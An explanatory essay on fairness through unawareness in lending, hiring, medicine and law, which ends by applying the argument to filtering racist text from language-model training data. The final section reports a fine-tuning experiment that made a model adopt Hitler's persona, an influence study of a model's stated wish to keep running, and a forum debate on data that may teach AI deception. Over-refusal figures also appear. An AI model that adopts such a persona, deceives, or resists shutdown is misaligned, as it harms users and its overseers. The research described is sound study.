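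The argument starts from a classifier that aims only for accuracy and accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of a good outcome. Suppose it accepts too few people from group b compared with group a. Among 100 people with a 45% chance, accepting them all would produce about 55 mistakes and refusing them all about 45, so accepting them adds about 10 mistakes. For 100 people with a 20% chance, it adds about 60. The way to narrow the gap with the fewest extra mistakes is therefore to use a separate cut-off for each group, accepting people in group b who are just below the original cut-off and refusing people in group a who are just above it.

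Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with a separate cut-off for each group is at least as accurate as any other classifier with the same acceptance rates. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but in practice they are never known exactly. Separate cut-offs also rank people within each group by their probabilities, and they can guarantee that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place because of the correction.

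A model that isn't given a protected attribute such as sex can only close a gap between groups by using features correlated with that attribute. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past employers had hired purely on experience, of which men had more. Women tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers applied a published method for equalising the hiring rates without giving the finished model anyone's sex. The model nearly equalised them by favouring long hair. Compared with the old rule, it newly rejected several short-haired women with over 12 years of experience and newly accepted some long-haired men. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

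Employers are unlikely to knowingly give a hiring model the length of applicants' hair, so Lipton and colleagues also used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers imitated a biased record by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections before training. The remaining features, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The equalising method changed 43 applicants from accepted to rejected, including five women whose other features the model associated with men.

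The method could raise the women's acceptance rate from 71.4% of the men's to at most 77.6%. At the same accuracy, separate cut-offs did only slightly better, reaching 78.3%. Their real advantage was that they could reach almost full parity while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The difference was larger on several public data sets. One task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. At equal accuracy, the equalising method predicted a high income for women at 29% of the rate for men, while separate cut-offs did so at 53%. Separate cut-offs reached parity on three other data sets, which covered credit default, employees leaving and customers leaving, but the equalising method did not. Both methods reached parity on the fifth data set.

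### Networks that infer the hidden attribute

If the other features completely determine the attribute, a powerful enough model can reconstruct it and still apply separate cut-offs. Such a model is blind only in that the attribute is not one of its inputs. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether this happens in neural networks, models that pass their input through many layers of simple calculations.

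They used a large collection of face photographs labelled with features such as smiling, young, male and wearing glasses. They picked nine of these and tried every combination of one feature to predict and another to protect, 72 pairs in all. For each pair they trained networks to minimise

prediction error + λ × (average score in one group − average score in the other)².

A larger λ pushes the network harder towards statistical parity. For each pair, Lohaus and colleagues trained twelve networks with different values of λ and only the photographs as input. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recover the protected feature from the numbers in each network's last layer, which the network uses to compute its answer.

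In 71 of the 72 pairs, the protected attribute became easier to recover as λ rose, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the model predicted whether people had labelled a face attractive, and sex was the protected attribute, the simple classifier's accuracy at recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. Lohaus and colleagues report a similar result for race.

A network can encode sex more clearly the more heavily its training penalizes gaps between its outputs for men and women. The result of Lipton and colleagues explains why, since telling the groups apart lets the network close such a gap with the least loss of accuracy.

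To see whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built an openly aware version. It had one output for attractiveness and another for sex, and combined them in a weighted sum. It matched the decisions of the supposedly blind networks about as well as a blind network matches itself after retraining from a different random start. They then replaced each person's inferred sex with a typical value for the other sex. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% from retraining alone.

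The substitution took place in the openly aware copy, not the original network, so it can't prove that any particular person lost out because of their sex. Where the penalty had narrowed the gap only slightly, as in one test with smiling, the result was unclear. Photographs also reveal sex far better than the applications to the master's programme did, and a model with weaker clues is more likely to behave like the one that relied on hair length. Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that try to remove the attribute entirely from a network's internal representation, and did not expect their findings to hold for those methods.

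Leaving the attribute out of the final decision therefore achieves less than it seems to. A model that can infer the attribute may apply different standards to different groups in a way that is hard to see, while one that can't may reward people for resembling a group they don't belong to. An explicit cut-off for each group at least lets people see the different standards and argue about them.

### Language models that treat every group the same

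Until recently, most fairness tests for language models swapped one group for another in a question and rewarded the model if its answer stayed the same. Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo argue that this is the wrong test when the groups differ in a relevant way. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), their summary of the research, gives examples. Google's Gemini wrongly advised that a synagogue must by law treat Catholic and Jewish applicants for the job of rabbi the same. Anthropic's Claude wrongly answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

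"Difference awareness" is the ability to treat groups differently. It is closer to what Dwork and colleagues had in mind than the title *Fairness Through Awareness* might suggest, because how similar two people are depends on the task. A Catholic and a Jewish applicant may be very different as candidates for rabbi but identical as candidates for the synagogue's accountant.

The Stanford researchers wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions covering eight scenarios to measure this ability. Some scenarios are descriptive and depend on facts, such as where US law permits employers to distinguish between groups. Others are normative and depend on values, such as whether it is more acceptable for some people than for others to wear a Native American war bonnet. In each scenario, half the questions call for different treatment and half for the same treatment, so a model can't do well by always drawing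 a distinction or never drawing one.

The researchers calculated two scores. The difference-awareness score is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers with the right one. The contextual-awareness score is the proportion of the model's answers drawing a distinction where the question called for one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about a third.

Researchers tested ten models from five families in late 2024. The two that did best on popular fairness tests scored nearly perfectly on them, but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. According to Stanford HAI, a score of 0.75 means a model treats groups the same in a quarter of the cases where it should treat them differently. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but no better difference awareness.

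The researchers tested a common way of trying to remove bias, using four published prompts that tell a model to be unbiased. One of them states that it is illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. The prompts lowered difference awareness in almost every case. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women are overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The instruction to be fair stopped these models from using relevant knowledge they had.

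Telling the models to pay more attention to differences didn't solve the problem either. Difference awareness rose, but contextual awareness fell, because the models also drew unwarranted distinctions. A general instruction to notice groups doesn't tell a model when group membership matters. For the normative questions, the researchers who wrote the answers made that judgement, and people who disagree with them about cultural appropriation would mark some answers differently. Half of the scenarios are also specific to the United States.

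More targeted training can do better. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise relevant differences between groups, and added steps to detect and repair harmful responses. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of responses that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

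## When hiding the attribute works

Deleting a protected attribute sometimes makes a model fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared pairs of models trained on the same data, one with the attribute as an input and one without. Leaving it out reduced accuracy by less than 1% and cut disparate impact, measured as the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions, by roughly 15 to 80%.

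### One adjustment for a whole group

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If sex is one of the features, z differs by the same amount between any man and any woman who are otherwise alike. Training sets that amount to account for the overall difference between the sexes. But the same shift in z changes some probabilities much more than others. A shift of 0.75 raises one probability from 90% to 95% and another from 50% to 68%. With a cut-off at 50%, a man whose prediction is between 50% and 68% passes, but a woman whose other features are identical fails.

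Höltgen and Oliver illustrated this with census data from New York. They predicted whether people earned at least $50,000, first from education and sex and then from education alone.

| | With sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Degree a man needs for a positive prediction | Associate's (two-year) | Bachelor's |
| Degree a woman needs | Master's | Bachelor's |
| Men with a positive prediction | 47.7% | 38.9% |
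| Women with a positive prediction | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 69.9% |

Removing sex changed the prediction for nearly a quarter of the women, yet accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points because it removed almost as many mistakes as it added. The gap went from 26.5 points in men's favour to 6 points in women's favour, since more of the women had advanced degrees.

Part of the original gap came from the rigidity of logistic regression. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, can adjust for sex differently at each level of education. Using both features, they reached 70.3% accuracy and a gap of 17.7 points. That gap is smaller than with logistic regression using sex, but still much larger than with logistic regression without it.

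Whether the model that omits sex is fairer depends on what the prediction is for. It slightly overestimates women's chances of earning $50,000 around the cut-off. An employer deciding whose qualifications merit a well-paid job could reasonably accept this, but a lender who needs to know what applicants actually earn might object.

### The same comparison on millions of people

Höltgen and Oliver then used fuller sets of features and three data sets. Two came from US census surveys, with up to 1.7 million people for predicting income and 3.2 million for predicting employment. The third covered 69,372 job seekers in Switzerland and was used to predict whether they would be employed for at least six of the next 24 months. The protected attributes were sex and race in the American data, and gender and citizenship in the Swiss data. Höltgen and Oliver trained logistic regression and boosted trees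 on each data set.

Leaving the attribute out sometimes raised accuracy slightly. Removing sex produced the largest cuts in disparate impact, about 80%, with logistic regression on the income data and with boosted trees on the employment data. Removing race cut the gap by around 20% in the American data, with almost no loss of accuracy. These data sets are large enough that the effect would probably not disappear with more data.

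On the income data, the real gap between men and women was 15 percentage points, but logistic regression with sex as an input produced a far larger one. A developer therefore could not defend that model just by pointing out that men really do earn more.

These results don't contradict the simulated college admissions, in which a race-aware algorithm did better for black students. That college used a separate list for each group, whereas Höltgen and Oliver applied one cut-off to everyone and didn't try to correct the gap. They also didn't compare deleting the attribute with using separate cut-offs, so their results show only that deleting it can work better than using it without any correction.

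### Many equally accurate models

Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task, which researchers call "model multiplicity". This is possible because, as with separate cut-offs, changing the decision on a borderline case reduces accuracy only slightly. Refusing an applicant with a 52% chance of repaying a loan, instead of approving them, adds 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 mistakes on average, compared with 0.8 for an applicant with a 90% chance.

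Suppose everyone's probability is at least c away from 50%. Changing a decision then costs at least 2c mistakes, so a model whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible can disagree with the best model on at most

ε / 2c

of all cases. If c is 5 percentage points and ε is 1 point, the two models can disagree about 10% of people. Höltgen and Oliver proved a tighter bound that takes into account how many people are at each distance from 50%.

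The disagreements can all fall within one group. If two groups are equally large and the models disagree about 10% of the population, all in group b, group b's approval rate can differ by 20 points between the models. In general, the difference in disparate impact is at most the share of people on whom the models disagree, divided by the smaller group's share of the population.

A developer who trains one model and checks only its accuracy has therefore picked one of many candidates without checking how the others treat each group. Training without the protected attribute produces another candidate, which may well be fairer but isn't guaranteed to be, as the bank that lent by postcode showed. Höltgen and Oliver recommend testing models with and without the attribute where possible, and requiring a clear justification for including it.

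Multiplicity also matters in US disparate-impact cases, where a plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap is a natural candidate. If the developer found it by deleting race, nobody can object that the lender treats applicants differently by race.

### Austria's job-seeker algorithm

Austria's employment service developed an algorithm to predict which unemployed people would find work. It divided them into groups with low, medium and high risk of long-term unemployment, and only the medium-risk group would get expensive job training. The published version lowered women's scores for being women and lowered them further for caring responsibilities, which did not affect men's scores. It placed 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group. Officials answered accusations of discrimination by arguing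 that the predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. The system faced legal and political disputes and was still not in use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote.

They didn't have the Austrian data, so they built an approximation with the Swiss data. It used the same prediction target and put anyone with less than a 25% chance of finding enough work in the high-risk group. In the table, ranking quality is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who found enough work above a randomly chosen person who didn't.

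| Model | Men at high risk | Women at high risk | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, leaving out gender would have made about 2% of women newly eligible for training. The model would have ranked people almost as well without excluding so many more women than men, which weakens the officials' defence. But the Swiss data has different features, and neither version tests whether medium-risk people benefit most from training. If high-risk people would benefit more, the scheme would be excluding the wrong people whatever its inputs.

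### Musicians behind a screen

Orchestra auditions are the best-known example of hiding an attribute from human judges. From the 1970s on, many American orchestras held auditions behind a screen, and some laid carpet so that the jury couldn't recognize women by the sound of their shoes. Women made up less than 5% of players in the top five orchestras in 1970 and about 25% by the late 1990s.

In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000) used audition records from eight orchestras to estimate how much the screen had contributed. In the raw figures, women did relatively worse in blind auditions. They thought this might be because screens drew a wider range of women into auditioning, so they compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen. In that comparison, the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds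 by 50% and her chance of winning a final severalfold, but it seemed to hurt women in semi-finals.

In the blog post *Did blind orchestra auditions really benefit women?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) argued that the data were too noisy to support those widely repeated figures. Relatively few musicians had auditioned under both conditions, so the estimates had large margins of error. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged that some of their main estimates were not statistically significant and that women appeared to do worse with screens in the semi-finals. The study is therefore weak evidence that screens helped women and poor evidence of how much they helped.

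A screen should still work better than an anonymous CV, because the jury hears the skill it is hiring for and the sound of a violin reveals little about the player's sex. A CV is much less direct evidence of ability, and an employer may need to know about the applicant's circumstances to interpret it.

### Race in kidney-function formulas

Doctors use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, better kidney function than others with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

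This adjustment could delay a transplant. American patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time once their estimate is 20 or lower. A white patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same unadjusted estimate would have it raised to 20.9 and have to wait until their kidneys got worse.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Lesley Inker and colleagues, 2021) tested several formulas on about 4,000 people whose kidney function researchers had measured directly. The table gives the median error, in millilitres of blood filtered per minute for a standard body size.

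| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New formula fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term nearly doubled the typical error for Black patients. Fitting a new formula without race spread the error across both groups, so the formula underestimated Black patients' kidney function and overestimated everyone else's. Inker and colleagues got more accurate results than either approach, with smaller differences between groups, by replacing race with a second blood marker of kidney function, cystatin C.

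The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Underestimating kidney function can get a patient specialist care or a place on the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reject a willing kidney donor. A professional task force recommended the new formula in 2021, and the US transplant network banned race-based estimates the following year.

From January 2023, the network also required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years' credit, and that over 2,800 of them had since received a transplant. Removing race from the formula prevented further delays, but hospitals could correct the earlier ones only because they had recorded their patients' race.

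### The law in late 2026

US law pushes many decision-makers towards leaving out race and sex, even when these traits are predictive. Hellman explains that courts apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, when a government treats people differently by race, and a somewhat easier test for sex. A neutral criterion that has a disparate impact is much easier to justify.

In July 2025, the Justice Department told recipients of federal money that the restrictions also cover some proxies. In its view, a neutral criterion is unlawful if a recipient chooses it to help or hurt a protected group. A university that prefers applicants whose parents didn't attend college, in order to admit more minority students, could be breaking the law on this reading.

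Federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its civil rights rules for recipients of federal funds, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026 the housing department proposed rescinding its own disparate-impact regulations, though Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, pointed out that court precedent would still allow housing claims. By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

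The CFPB's 2026 rule against disparate-impact claims in lending also restricts for-profit lenders' special purpose credit programmes, which direct loans to disadvantaged groups. The bureau cited the Supreme Court's Harvard decision, and Mondaq's *Regulation B rulemaking finalized* describes the bureau's concern that programmes based on race or sex could be unconstitutional. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

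Many states still recognise disparate impact. In 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026). Model multiplicity is a partial answer, since a lender can sometimes find a model that has a smaller racial gap and doesn't take race as an input. But the lender can't know that the gap is smaller without some information about applicants' race.

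The European Union allows organisations to use sensitive data for this kind of check. Its AI Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, on the grounds that correcting bias is a substantial public interest. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

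The permission covers special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out strict conditions. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also limit who can see the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The extension to other systems creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed many high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028.

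### Conditions that favour hiding

Hiding an attribute works best when the remaining features reveal little about it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much this matters. They changed some or all of the good outcomes recorded for a disadvantaged group in the training data to bad ones, trained models without the protected attribute as an input, and tested them on unaltered records. They measured the gap between groups in how often the model correctly predicted a good outcome. Proxy strength in the table is the chance that a classifier using only the other features can tell which of two people from different groups belongs to which group.

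| Prediction and hidden attribute | Proxy strength | Gap with original records | Gap with all good outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 93% | 8 points | 55 points |
| Disease on chest X-rays, sex | Over 99% | 1 point | 48 points |
| Reoffending, race | 69% | 17 points | 15 points |
| Employment, race | 68% | 5 points | 9 points |

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. A model with race as an input could have learned to predict a bad outcome for every member of the disadvantaged group, since the altered records contained no exceptions. A model without race or strong proxies couldn't single out that group. But because weak proxies remained, the false records still made the models less likely to correctly predict good outcomes in both groups, including the advantaged one.

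Hiding an attribute also makes more sense when the decision-maker is likely to misuse it. A prejudiced jury can't act on a musician's sex without knowing it. Hiding the attribute backfired in the French trial of anonymous CVs, where the firms had volunteered and were less likely to misuse it.

A decision-maker can also be indifferent to fairness without being prejudiced. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2023) analysed a regulator who wants accurate decisions and similar error rates across groups, and a company that wants only accuracy. The regulator controls which inputs the company can use, and the company chooses the algorithm. They proved that banning group membership as an input makes every such regulator worse off if the other inputs are "group-balanced". Inputs are group-balanced when the algorithm that is best for each group makes fewer mistakes on that group than on the other.

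The proof doesn't rule out a ban when the inputs are unbalanced. Suppose a hospital's records are much less accurate for poor patients than for rich ones, so that even the algorithm that is best for poor patients makes more mistakes on them. A ban may then do no harm for some regulators. The regulator can also blur an input instead of removing it, for example by adding random noise. Liang and colleagues showed that if the company is allowed to use group membership, banning any other input that affects decisions is worse for every regulator than blurring it suitably. If the company isn't allowed to use group membership, also banning another input, such as test scores in college admissions, can be best for some regulators.

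The case for hiding the attribute is strongest when nobody plans to use it to correct anything. Separate cut-offs for each group can close a gap while losing less accuracy than deleting the attribute would, but many American lenders and employers can't legally use them, and others may not want to. In practice, they are often choosing between a model that uses the attribute only to predict more accurately and a model that doesn't use it at all. Höltgen and Oliver compared these two and found that the model without the attribute was usually fairer.

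## The argument carried over to harmful moral perspectives

The case against deleting race from a lending model suggests a similar case against deleting racism from a language model's training text. Researchers have argued for parts of this parallel separately, but none seems to have published all of it, so any full statement is a reconstruction.

The blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) comes closest to extending the argument to harmful moral perspectives. It proposes keeping racist documents in the pretraining data so that the model gains knowledge, then using a second round of training to teach it how to behave. For example, developers could reward the model for arguing against a racist thesis when a user asks for an essay defending it. The post compares this to raising an anti-racist child, whom parents should teach about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter from it.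 The writer calls the analogy very imperfect and doesn't connect the proposal to the research on protected attributes.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that fairness through unawareness is impossible for language models because their training data is unstructured and their workings are hard to inspect. A developer working with a table of loan applicants can at least delete the column for race. Web text has no such column, and race comes up in names, obituaries and family recipes. But this argument is about information on people's race, and removing a racist outlook is a different task.

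### The premises

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Traces of harmful moral perspectives remain in ordinary text after developers remove the documents that openly argue for them.
2. A model that can't represent such a perspective can't recognise or offset its influence.
3. Representing a perspective doesn't by itself make a model act on it.
4. So developers should let a model learn these perspectives and then correct its behaviour, instead of trying to keep it ignorant.

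The conclusion also assumes that developers can and will make the correction. The same assumption matters in lending, where models that used a protected attribute only to predict more accurately often had larger gaps between groups than models without it. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on racist text and then does the post-training badly may end up with a worse assistant than a developer who filtered the text out.

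The table shows how the parts of the two cases correspond.

| Part | Lending model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The applicant's race | A racial supremacist outlook |
| Proxy | A postcode that tracks race | Polite wording that carries the outlook's judgements |
| Decision | Whether to approve the loan | What the assistant tells the user |
| Audit | Comparing approval rates between groups | Testing the assistant on cases that a supremacist would judge differently from other people |
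| Correction | A separate cut-off for each group | Post-training that rewards the assistant for noticing the outlook and objecting to it |

### A politely worded housing policy

Suppose a housing association asks an assistant to tidy up its draft policy for letting flats. The draft gives priority to applicants whose grandparents lived in the town, to "preserve the settled character of the estate". It names no ethnic group, but one group only began moving to the town thirty years ago, and 5% of its families meet the condition, compared with 70% of other families. Suppose also that the town's landlords once openly refused to let to this group, and started using phrases like "settled character" when the law banned open refusals.

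An assistant that doesn't know this history has little reason to see more in the draft than a preference for local people. It might correct the grammar and suggest requiring applicants to document their grandparents' residence, which would make the exclusion easier to enforce. An assistant that knows the history can point out whom the rule would exclude and ask what the association is trying to achieve. It can also suggest a different rule, such as ranking applicants by how long they have waited.

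An assistant could also catch the problem without knowing anything about supremacism, by comparing how many families in each group meet the condition. But the association didn't supply figures or ask for a comparison, and an assistant can't investigate every clause of every document it edits. An assistant that knows the supremacist outlook can tell which clauses to check. This knowledge also helps if the association replaces the condition about grandparents with a required recommendation from a current resident. Nobody would have figures for the new rule yet, but a model that can predict what someone hostile to the group would want can see that the rule might have the same effect.

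This knowledge can also mislead the assistant. A different association might favour local families so that people can live near their elderly parents, and an assistant that has learned to distrust such rules could wrongly accuse it of racism. A hostel that reserves rooms for refugees who speak a particular language also favours an ethnic group, but for a defensible reason. The assistant therefore needs to learn both the history and when it is relevant.

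*Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) defends the second premise on statistical grounds. A classifier needs examples of both classes to learn the boundary between them, so a model trained without undesirable text may fail to tell it from acceptable text. If someone must censor a model, the book says it is better to do so after pretraining. It cites a study of 204 image-recognition models under 213 test conditions, which found that diverse training data made models more robust, but this is remote evidence about moral judgement. The argument is also incomplete without a reason why developers couldn't supply the bad examples during post-training.

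Language models provide more direct evidence. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made a model less likely to generate toxic text but also worse at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) suggests that if a model's knowledge of toxicity is hard to eliminate in post-training, developers could instead strengthen that knowledge from the start, so that the model has better "self-awareness" when it generates toxic text.

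### Four abilities that "modelling" can cover

"Modelling a perspective" can refer to four abilities, and the argument doesn't need all of them.

| Ability | In the housing example |
|---|---|
| Recognising the perspective | Noticing that the draft resembles rules once used to exclude the group |
| Predicting its judgements | Working out which new rule a supremacist would favour |
| Voicing it | Writing a speech for a supremacist landlord in a play |
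| Adopting it | Advising the association as a supremacist would, though nobody asked for that |

The first premise, that traces remain in ordinary text, matters only if they can lead a model to adopt some of the perspective's judgements. For example, an assistant might approve the draft because its training text presents such rules as normal. It wouldn't need to recognise the perspective, just as the bank's model could favour one group by postcode without a record of who belonged to it.

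The second premise requires recognition, and also prediction when the wording is new. The third premise is that a model can have both abilities without adopting the perspective. None of the premises requires the model to voice the perspective, though novelists and historians may want it to.

Developers can't easily teach a language model to predict a perspective's judgements without also enabling it to express them. A language model writes by predicting text, so one that predicts a segregationist's speeches well can also write them. Post-training can teach the assistant when to write them. Recognizing such speeches requires less ability, since a classifier can flag them without being able to write them.

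Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, give a theoretical reason to separate understanding a value from endorsing it. On their account, the concept of fairness consists of its connections to everything people have meant by it, including when they disagree about it. A model trained on a wide range of text learns these connections before anyone trains it to favour a particular view, so it can represent many conflicting moral systems at once.

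Pock and colleagues' account also raises a problem for the conclusion that developers should correct a model after it has learned these perspectives. They suggest that training on human feedback might cause a structural "forgetting" of a value's history. An assistant could then learn to praise fair housing while becoming worse at recognising what "settled character" used to mean. They did not test this experimentally, so how much understanding a model loses in post-training remains an empirical question.

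An experiment by Owain Evans and his colleagues shows how a model can go from representing a perspective to adopting it. Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described the work in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The researchers fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further after its main training, on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and favourite music, given as the assistant's own answers. Each fact fits many people, but the full set matches Adolf Hitler.

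After this training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, expressed Hitler's political views, and talked about expanding Germany's territory, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the data.

The result gives the third premise some support, because the model had learned a great deal about Hitler before the fine-tuning without adopting his outlook. But fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless-looking data was enough to make the model adopt it. Evans explained that this was possible because the model had learned during pretraining whom the facts in the data describe. Learning about a perspective may not make a model act on it, but it can make the perspective easier to adopt later.

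### What removing every trace would cost

To keep a model ignorant of racial supremacism, filtering would have to remove nearly every text from which it could learn the outlook, including many that don't promote it. A history of segregation has to explain what segregationists believed, and a novel may give a racist character a convincing voice. Court reports repeat landlords' excuses for discrimination, and a civil rights speech has to describe the racism it opposes.

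Suppose a collection of a million documents has 1,000 that argue for supremacism and 20,000 that describe or oppose it. A filter catches 95% of the first kind and wrongly removes 10% of the second. It leaves 50 documents that argue for supremacism and 18,000 others from which a model could still learn what supremacists think. It also removes 2,000 descriptions and criticisms, about twice the 950 supremacist documents it catches. Developers would have to delete much of the historical record to remove the remaining 18,000.

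Real filters are also crude. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), most of them block particular web addresses, remove documents containing blacklisted words, or score each document with a classifier. A word list would miss the housing association's draft, which contains no offensive words, but it might well remove a tenant's account of the insults she heard when a landlord turned her away.

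These errors can affect the people filtering is supposed to protect. *Toxicity of the Commons* notes that blocking pornography has also reduced the amount of LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English, and that aggressive filters can remove high-quality writing. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that removing toxic text has marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. It also reports that the filtered models became less capable in general.

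A model may be able to infer what was removed by combining the remaining documents, even if each one looks harmless. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference by fine-tuning a language model on distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. In another test, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. In both tests, no training example contained the answer.

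The Paris and Hitler experiments show that checking documents one at a time isn't enough to control what a model learns from them together. Qureshi raised this as a problem for filtering, and Evans agreed that a filter could pass every example in the Hitler data. The experiments don't show that a model could reconstruct an outlook absent from its training data, because both models had already learned about their subject in pretraining. A model would rarely need to reconstruct racial supremacism, though, because so much ordinary text describes it directly.

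The first premise is therefore very likely true as a claim about what a model can learn, but less certain as a claim about what influences its behaviour. A history that condemns segregation teaches a model what segregationists thought, but it might make the model less likely to agree with them. Developers who filter may only want to weaken the perspective's influence, which doesn't require removing every trace of it.

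### Whether ignorance can last

Contributors to the online forum LessWrong debated this distinction in relation to AI deception. TurnTrout (2025) argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a model on text predicting that powerful AI will have bad goals may make the model more likely to adopt them. One possible remedy is to filter out some of that text.

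The commenter Raemon accepted that this might matter for early systems, but expected a model with superhuman abilities to rediscover the same ideas. Raemon also wanted to use slightly superhuman AI to help make much stronger systems safe, and didn't see how it could help without knowing how such systems go wrong. David James agreed, and asked how a model could stay ignorant of deception even if developers removed every form of it from the training data.

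TurnTrout replied that the proposal never depended on the model's ignorance. A model may well find out that deception exists, but training it on text that says AI systems deceive could still strengthen the link between being an AI and deceiving. The essay compares this to training a model on more mathematics than code, which will make it more inclined towards mathematics even though nobody is hiding code from it. TurnTrout also thought that a clever model that noticed a gap in its training data would probably not start behaving as the missing text predicted, and proposed experiments to test this.

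A simplified formula separates the two ideas. Suppose a model's answer to a question can come from any of several perspectives, numbered k. Then

P(answer | question) = Σₖ P(k | question) · P(answer | k, question).

The second factor is what the model would answer from perspective k, and an ignorant model would have no such answer. The first factor is how readily the question brings up that perspective, which is what TurnTrout hoped to change. Suppose filtering reduces the weight of a supremacist perspective from 2% to 0.5% when a user asks for help with a housing policy. The assistant then answers from that perspective 5 times in 1,000 instead of 20. It may still be able to write the racist landlord's speech, because a request for the speech raises the weight again.

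Raemon largely accepted the prediction for near-term models, but thought it mattered little whether AI systems less capable than people deceive anyone. That reply is weaker when applied to racism, because an assistant doesn't have to be superhuman to help a housing association turn families away.

Bronson Schoen, another commenter, doubted that removing the most obvious documents would achieve much. The essay cited research that had identified the training documents that most influenced a model's stated wish to keep running. The most influential was a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Schoen pointed out that the second was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake, with no AI in it, and took this to mean that the model's understanding of self-preservation didn't depend on fiction about AI. Similarly, a model could learn to defend exclusion from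 text that has nothing to do with race, such as stories about villages that distrust strangers.

*Filtering vs finetuning* predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because they would get better at inferring what a racist request was asking for, even without similar examples in their training data. It also predicted that teaching models how to behave would get easier, because they would need fewer examples. The writer, who worked on that kind of training, said they had no strong opinion about which method developers should use at the time.

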